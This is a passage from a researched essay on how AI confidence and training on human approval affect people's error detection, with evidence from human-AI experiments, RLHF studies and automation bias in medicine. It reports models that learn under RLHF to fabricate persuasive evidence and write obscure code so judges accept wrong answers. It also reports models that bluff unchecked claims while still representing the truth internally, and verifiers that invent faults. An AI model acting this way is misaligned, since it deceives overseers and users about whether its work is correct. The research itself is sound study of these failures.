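If confident wording reduces error reports on both sound and flawed texts, readers may have shifted their response criterion without losing any sensitivity, as in outcome A of the first section. Park and colleagues find that tone has the largest effect for missing steps, which might indicate a real loss of sensitivity to that kind of error. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the report rates on sound texts, separated by tone.

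Missing steps are also the errors most like gaps in a proof, and readers were bad at spotting them even without the confident wording. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. The word "clearly" before a gap encourages a mathematician to think the same.

Whether the AI's verdict matches the accepted one may matter as much as its tone. When the verdict went against the accepted one, 27% of readers reported an error in sound reasoning, compared with 4% when the two agreed. Readers evidently judged the reasoning partly by whether they liked its conclusion. Referees may do something similar when a proof reaches a result that everyone in the field already believes.

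### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Assertive wording may discourage objections, but whether hedges encourage them depends on where they appear. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who cannot see the board describes a piece for an AI to find and place. Participants read the AI's reply and decided whether to accept the move.

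When the reply included a precise description of the piece but no hedges, participants accepted 57% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones. Poelitz and colleagues, who knew which moves were wrong, then added hedges to about half of the wrong ones. Acceptance fell to 36% for wrong moves but only to 74% for right ones.

No real model has a list of its own mistakes, so in another version the researchers placed the same hedges wherever the AI's own estimates showed uncertainty. Participants now accepted 50% of the wrong moves and 60% of the right ones. The hedges reduced acceptance of right moves more than wrong ones, leaving participants worse at telling the two apart than with no hedges. The AI sounded about equally confident in both hedged versions, with average ratings of 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, so the earlier benefit came from the position of the hedges and not from the softer tone.

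*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), an analysis of how language models answer questions, found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40% were wrong. A reader given one right answer and one wrong answer, and using only the hedges to tell them apart, would do only slightly better than chance. People who ignore a model's hedges may therefore lose little useful information.

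### Relying on an answer without checking it

In the experiments described above, people judged whether something was wrong. A larger group of studies measures reliance, meaning whether people use an AI's answer. These studies are less direct evidence about checking, because someone can rely on an answer without looking for errors in it.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants a hard geography question and only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was confident, they chose to rely on the answer 66% of the time in English, 62% in German, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. Hedged openings discouraged reliance less in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, and readers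 seem to have given it less weight for that reason.

Rathi and colleagues call this overreliance, but relying on a confident answer isn't necessarily a mistake. When GPT-4o, the best model they tested, used confident wording on a set of exam questions, it was right about 85% of the time. They also observed that people rely even more on plain answers, which have no words about certainty, than on emphatically confident ones. This is more relevant to proofs, because most statements in a proof are plain in this sense. Readers might therefore rely on an AI proof almost as much if every "clearly" were deleted, although the results of Park and colleagues suggest that such words do have some effect of their own.

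Proofs contain reasons, which also persuade people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

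| What came with Theta's answer | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with bare wrong answers was so high because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But the links were all real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews experiments of this kind, mentions that citations can increase trust even when they offer weak support.

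Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with these three wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions arose by accident in three particular questions. The 70% rate is still remarkable, given that readers could find the error about Brazil by dividing two numbers in the explanation.

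### An experiment with mathematics problems

The 2026 study closest to mathematics is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates who knew the basics but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

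Participants who saw only the answer accepted 54% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. Those who also saw the model's full chain of reasoning accepted 54% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones. Acceptance was therefore higher only for right answers, although Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness. The reasoning seems to have helped people recognise right answers.

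Readers accepted slightly more of the wrong answers, 58%, when they saw a short argument that the answer was correct, written afterwards by another model. They accepted fewer, 47%, when the explanation argued both for and against the answer. Each group made about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

The type of explanation varied here while the tone stayed the same. Arguing both for and against an answer is more cautious than arguing only for it, but it also gives the reader objections to consider. If this works, it may be a better remedy than softer wording.

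Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem at once, and saw only the AI's answer, judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% among those who said they could not solve it. People who can do the mathematics themselves don't need to go by how the answer looks. It is harder to say how experts judge mathematics that they could not easily have produced.

### Why a confident style persuades people

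*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists assertive phrasing and a confident tone among the features that can make people rely too much on language models. Psychologists had already spent decades studying the same tendency in how people respond to each other.

One explanation is the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked participants to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that matched how often the stocks rose, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident estimates. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

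The heuristic is sensible when people sound sure mainly about things they know. It is less sensible with a model that sounds equally sure about everything, as the first section showed using Bayes' rule. People's preference for confidence also has limits. In the eleven studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave probabilities or a range of outcomes. Perhaps a model could state which steps of a proof it had checked without losing readers' respect, while a general apology at the start would lower their opinion of it.

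People can also turn against confident speakers who prove to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), mock jurors evaluated witnesses in a trial. At first they found the more confident witness more believable. Once they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake, they found the one who had been less sure about the mistaken detail more believable. But in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013), members of a group still thought well of colleagues whose overconfidence had been exposed.

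Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI model's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. This suggests that mathematicians who have caught a model in several confident errors will become more careful with it. But they can learn only from the errors they catch, and a referee who misses one will overestimate the model's accuracy.

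*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) is a well-known demonstration that a lively style can hide a lack of substance. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor and introduced him to groups of psychiatrists, psychologists and educators as Dr Myron Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The audiences rated his lecture on game theory and the training of doctors favourably, although it consisted largely of double talk and contradictions.

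The original Dr Fox study had no comparison lecture, so it could not show how much of the lecturer's good ratings came from his style, his invented credentials or the audience's politeness. Later experiments varied a lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content separately. Reviewing them in *Educational Seduction* (1982), Abrami, Leventhal and Perry concluded that expressiveness had a large effect on students' ratings of the teacher and a small effect on how much they learned, while the reverse was true of content. For *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed the original recording to new audiences, who enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned much from it. The Dr Fox studies are therefore much stronger evidence that style earns good ratings than that it prevents people from noticing nonsense. The same caution applies to the link between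 assertiveness and quality in Hosking and colleagues' data.

The task in Eriksson's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012) is closer to refereeing. He gave 200 people with experience of reading research the abstracts of two papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and asked them to judge the research's quality. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one abstract, where it made no sense. The abstract with the equation tended to get the higher rating, but he did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

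### From crowdworkers to referees

That exception is somewhat encouraging for mathematics. People seem to defer to technical language most when they can't evaluate it, and mathematicians can evaluate an equation. But a single meaningless formula in a sociology abstract is easy for them to judge. A mathematician checking an AI proof in a neighbouring specialism might be in much the same position as Eriksson's sociologists.

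A referee also has more time than a crowdworker. A crowdworker with three minutes for two answers has little choice but to rely on first impressions. Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported spending eight to ten hours on a paper, which is enough to check some parts properly but not all, and tone is most likely to influence how the referee judges the rest. If the model that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos proposed for famous names also holds for tone, tone should have little effect on a step that the referee works through and more on a step that the referee decides to take on trust.

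Some AI proofs use assertive wording at the steps where it could do the most harm. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports a test in which at least two expert referees graded each AI solution to a set of research problems. The referees often complained that the solutions gave meticulous detail on routine parts but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result.

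These are missing steps and weak citations, which lay readers in the other experiments handled badly but the experts here noticed. We can't tell from the experts' reports how many similar gaps they missed, but the reports do show that the phrase "standard arguments" doesn't reliably stop a specialist who has been asked to grade a proof from objecting. The sudden drop in detail may even have helped them notice the gaps, because it is the kind of cue that Tao fears polished AI writing will remove.

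Experts miss fewer errors than non-experts, but they still miss many. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, found that experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. The study did not vary tone, so its results suggest that experts can overlook many errors for reasons other than tone.

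AI graders can also give polished mathematics too much credit, so the error doesn't depend on a human reader feeling intimidated. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that *ProofGrader*, an AI system that marks proofs, sometimes gives high scores to flawed solutions with sophisticated frameworks and technical vocabulary because it fails to verify the conditions they depend on. An editor who used such a system to screen submissions could send referees papers already selected partly for their polish.

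Experts also sometimes reject good AI proofs. When several people independently graded answers to the research-level questions in *IMProofBench* (2025), their 0-to-3 grades for overall progress matched in only 56% of comparisons. Some disagreements arose because a second grader didn't know that a theorem the AI cited existed and applied, and so marked a good solution as wrong. A grader who trusted the model's confident citation would have graded the solution correctly.

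## Training on human approval and the acceptance of wrong answers

AI developers pay people to do work similar to that of the crowdworkers who marked so few errors in assertive answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model towards the kind that people rate highly. If raters overlook errors in a certain kind of answer, training can make that kind more common. RLHF could therefore explain why a model comes to write wrong answers that people accept.

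### How approval becomes a training signal

In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *s*. They usually fit the scores so that the probability of people choosing answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)). They then train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

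Training can amplify even a mild preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose an assertive answer over an equally correct cautious one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the assertive answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of assertive wording by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, a model that used to write assertively half the time will do so about 98% of the time.

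In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things a developer might measure. True correctness is what the developer wants, but establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. Human approval is how people with limited time judge an answer. The trained proxy is the automatic score that stands in for approval during training, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. The proxy has the same weaknesses as the raters, so if invented statistics impress raters, they will also score well. A model can raise its score by being right more often or by exploiting what raters miss, but only the second is possible when a problem is too hard for it.

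### An experiment from 2024

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens by training two small models, both primitive by 2026 standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

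For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a proxy that imitated the raters. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.59 for the proxy and 0.49 for actual correctness, while human verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

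Thirty-five of the judges had experience of reading and question-answering, and they had three minutes per question. The other 10 were students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, but three minutes is not enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words).

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after | Change in approval |
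|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance.

The experiments on tone left open whether people had become more reluctant to object or worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and these figures also help answer that. If the share of correct outputs did not change, the changes in approval and in mistaken verdicts imply that, out of every 100 outputs, the judges accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones in the three set-ups. The number of right outputs they rejected rose by about 5 in the first set-up, fell by 1 in the second and stayed the same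 in the third. If the judges had only become more reluctant to object, they would also have rejected clearly fewer right outputs. So this was mostly a loss of sensitivity, like outcome B in the first section.

The judges were just as diligent after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This points to the flawed proxy, rather than optimisation itself, as the cause.

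### Invented evidence and unreadable code

The judges' comments suggest that invented evidence misled them as well as a confident tone. Before RLHF, the reading model already made up evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After RLHF, the made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

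The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, an argument sometimes began by supporting option A and ended by supporting option B, which revealed the error. After RLHF, the model's arguments kept to one option, and their mistakes in causal reasoning were harder to see. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even a judge who looked up the quotation could be misled.

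In programming, the judges looked for places where code often breaks, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. RLHF made these mistakes rarer, but it also made wrong programs harder to read, with more tangled loops and fewer separate functions. Judges who could not follow a program relied on their own three to five tests, and many wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find because the code was clearly structured.

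Most of these changes are to content and could be made without adding words like "clearly". The study is therefore evidence for a broader claim than one about assertive wording, namely that training on approval can make errors harder to catch. This is closer to Tao's worry about polish than to Yang-Hui He's about intimidation. Referees who first check where people usually go wrong could miss errors in the same way as the students who looked for familiar bugs.

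### A dispute about the training set-up

The result was alarming because Wen and colleagues said they had used a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs made the procedure unrealistic. They examined the code and reran the version of the reading task that used the general reward model.

Their forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, so in most cases the model could not have worked out the answer from the text that remained. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but not for being right. In the rerun, the trained models guessed an answer and then defended it, giving the same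 letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy substantially, to over 70%. When they truncated the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was around chance, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. So access to the passage explains the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts may explain why the original pattern disappeared.

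Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were deliberate. They argued that real raters don't have time to check a long document, so a reward model without the document simulates them, and that truncation is common in popular training software. The design is reasonable for studying what flawed supervision can do, but their paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention these features. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judging. In the programming task, the truncation they found was milder, cutting off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

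Their critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But people still accepted more wrong answers from a model trained against a judge who could not tell which answers were right, and this finding may be more relevant to research mathematics. Someone grading a new proof has the whole text but may not be able to tell whether a hard step is valid, and a model working on a problem beyond its ability is in a similar position to one that has seen only a tenth of the story.

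### Reward models and hedges

The evidence above doesn't show that RLHF favours a confident tone in particular. Giving reward models the same answer in different wordings tests this more directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports an early experiment in which researchers added confidence scores to answers. The reward models tended to rate responses with high stated confidence higher, regardless of their quality.

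*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the bias was mainly against doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements even less. The human raters whose choices are used to train such models also marked down hedges, and slightly preferred plain text to text with words of certainty. Training on these scores should therefore produce flat, unhedged prose more than it produces "obviously" and "without doubt". In the study by Rathi and colleagues, people relied most on that plain style.

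Newer reward models have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, including the model that led a standard ranking at the time. They compared answers phrased as "The answer is..." with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

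A reward model that can't tell whether an answer is right can score answers somewhat more accurately by penalising hedges, because models hedge more often when they are wrong. But training with this penalty leads the language model to leave hedges out of its wrong answers too, so their absence no longer helps the reward model identify right answers. This is one way the signal Tao describes could become unreliable. However, the tests used single-sentence answers, and a hedge on one lemma in a long proof might lower the score much less.

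Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's penalty for hedging by removing one direction from its internal activity, without lowering its accuracy on a general test. Corrections can also go too far. Earlier reward models favoured long answers, and after developers selected training data to prevent this, several newer models scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

### Rewards for answers that can be checked

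By 2026 developers were training models in mathematics largely on problems whose answers a program can check. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the usual reward as 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Because no human rates the answer, persuasive wording does not increase the reward.

The reward still discourages a model from admitting ignorance. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer, a guess earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that after such training, models often give assertive answers where they previously refused. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe models that become excessively confident in wrong answers, and argue mathematically that training for accuracy alone can conflict with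 training for honest confidence. The wrong answers sound sure even though the model was not rewarded for convincing a reader.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a partly checkable reward teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python program and says whether the program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. The answer "correct" is not checked, so it receives a fixed reward *b* even when the program has a bug. A valid counterexample receives *r* and an invalid one receives nothing.

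Suppose a valid counterexample earns a reward of *r*, an unchecked "correct" earns *b*, and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*. On a buggy program, attempting a counterexample then earns *pr* on average, while answering "correct" always earns *b*. To a first approximation, the model should remain honest if *pr* is greater than *b*. For one of the models, 73.5% of attempted counterexamples were valid, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

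Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on this task, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model answered honestly on at most 20% of the relevant items. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. Runs slightly below 1 could also recover, because the checker rewarded only valid work, which raised *p* during training. As a control, they replaced the checker with a lottery that gave rewards at random at the same average rate. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with the checker did not.

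In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training, and it could still distinguish true claims from false ones after the collapse. The model still represented the right answer but no longer gave it. This is worse for a reader than an ordinary error, because the model's output leaves out internal evidence that its claim is false.

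Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unproved claims to study bluffing. When they rewarded only claims with a valid certificate, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. They also found that rewarding bug reports too heavily did harm. With *pr*/*b* at 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

A written proof has no such exact certificate, and a correct final answer is a poor substitute. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer through bad logic or errors that cancel out. They found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted invalid proofs even when the flaws were obvious.

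### Graders in place of raters

Shao and colleagues built an AI verifier to judge proofs so that they could train a model to write them. Mathematical experts gave each proof in a sample of AI proofs a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The researchers trained the verifier to predict these scores, then used the verifier's scores to train the proof-writing model. This resembles RLHF, which also uses a proxy that has learned from human judgements, but the raters here were experts applying a standard of rigour, and the verifier had to list the faults it found before giving a score.

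The verifier itself also had an incentive to look right. It received full reward for giving a bad proof the correct low score, even if it had invented the faults. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check that the faults were real, and its average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. When the researchers asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made part of its reward depend on honest self-assessment.

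The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, with human experts marking its best proofs. So training against an AI grader can teach a model to write correct proofs, not just ones the grader accepts, at least at competition level. Competition problems are easier to grade than research, though, because experts already know how to solve them.

Developers may use weaker graders to keep costs down. For *QED-Nano* (2026), a small model that writes proofs, the developers chose a smaller, faster model as the judge because training requires so many verdicts. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive language raised AI judges' scores for incorrect mathematics.

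Some developers try to prevent this through the grader's instructions. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the instructions forbid the judge from rewarding "confident wording" or stylistic polish by themselves. The instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines marking criteria, discourage hedging instead. They tell a model to look for criteria that reward "epistemic hedging", and they give "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" as an example of a bad criterion. The aim is to stop evasive answers from earning marks, which makes sense for a business analysis, but a referee checking a proof needs unproved assumptions to be labelled.

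A grader's mistakes matter more when the problems are harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at very hard problems and only 2 of its proofs are right. If the grader accepts both, along with 10% of the 98 wrong ones, about 10 of the 12 rewarded proofs are wrong. On problems the model solves half the time, the same grader would reward 50 right proofs and 5 wrong ones. Training reinforces whatever got the wrong proofs accepted, which could equally be a confident tone or a well-hidden gap. Developers can leave out the hardest problems, and *QED-Nano* dropped any on which no attempt succeeded. But if the grader decides what counts as success, a problem stays in whenever the grader accepts a wrong proof.

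## Automation bias among doctors and other trained professionals

Unlike most crowdworkers, pilots and doctors are trained to check what they read. Psychologists have spent about thirty years studying how they respond to advice from machines. In much of this research the machine produces only a warning or a number, so the results show how far trained people defer to output that has no tone.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice when better evidence is available. A referee makes an omission error by passing a false lemma because an AI checker did not flag it, and a commission error by accepting the lemma because it is stated as true in an AI-generated proof.

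Complacency, which overlaps with both, means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works, typically while busy with other tasks. Unlike a complacent pilot, who doesn't look at the instruments, a pilot with automation bias may look at them and still trust the computer over them.

### Errors in the cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported one of the founding experiments on automation bias. According to Aviation Today (2000), the researchers divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and had them use a basic flight simulator. One group had a computer aid that announced events needing a response, while the other had only the instruments. The participants knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

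When the aid failed to announce an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

In a report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka points out that the comparison on identical events rules out general inattention as the cause of the omissions. Skitka also notes that the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it worked properly.

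Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. If referees do the same, asking them whether they checked a step may not reveal much.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training, instructions and working in teams do not prevent automation bias. They explain both problems mainly by attention. People may not look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or may look at it without taking it in.

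### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion on the screen

Researchers have since studied automation bias mainly in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

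| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures compare accuracy under wrong suggestions with accuracy under correct ones, not with accuracy when there was no suggestion. The drop in accuracy therefore includes both the loss of help from correct suggestions and the harm done by wrong ones.

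*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers, three at each of three experience levels, assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Groups this small provide only weak evidence that long experience gives complete protection, but other research also links expertise to less automation bias. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, experts and people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to follow wrong advice.

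So Parasuraman and Manzey were right that expertise doesn't remove the bias, but it seems to reduce it. In mathematics, the relevant expertise may be narrow. A specialist in one field who referees an AI proof that draws on another could be closer to the inexperienced radiologists than we would expect from their years of experience.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give reasons for their suggestions, unlike a system that suggests only a BI-RADS category. Recent trials have tested what happens when those reasons lead to the wrong diagnosis.

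*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment for which researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

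The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered recommendations scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, scores on the three altered cases fell by about 28 points. The drop may have been larger among physicians who read the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

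Like the mammogram experiment, this trial had no control group without access to AI. It shows that physicians, despite their training, did much worse when the advice was bad than when it was good, but not that bad advice made them do worse than they would have done alone.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *From model failure to system harm* describes another experiment, in which 457 clinicians became 11.3 points less accurate when they used a systematically biased AI.

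Not every study finds that doctors defer to wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Accuracy fell by about 21% among non-physicians but held steady among physicians. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The Pakistani physicians may have been less experienced or had harder cases, and a trial with 22 people in each group can easily overstate an effect.

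Evidence from everyday practice is harder to interpret. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya that used a language model in 2024. Reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes, but nobody knows how many of those decisions the clinicians would have made without the model. In 118 cases, however, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely absent from the final version.

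### Why following the machine can still pay

Someone who relies on a machine will do worse on the cases it gets wrong and better on the cases it gets right. The overall effect depends on how common each kind of case is and how the person responds to it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report counts for both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations and answered again.

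The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the physician adopted the AI's answer in 110 of them. In only 48 decisions was the physician right at first and the AI wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those, or about a third.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw AI advice and estimated again. They rarely changed their judgements, but across 560 assessments the advice led them to abandon 38 right ones and correct only 29 wrong ones.

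The largest test of the overall effect is the Swedish breast-screening trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each woman's risk to decide whether one or two of them would read her images (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

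Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI helped find more cancers without raising more false alarms. In the first section's terms, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. AI also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Between screenings, 82 cancers came to light in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

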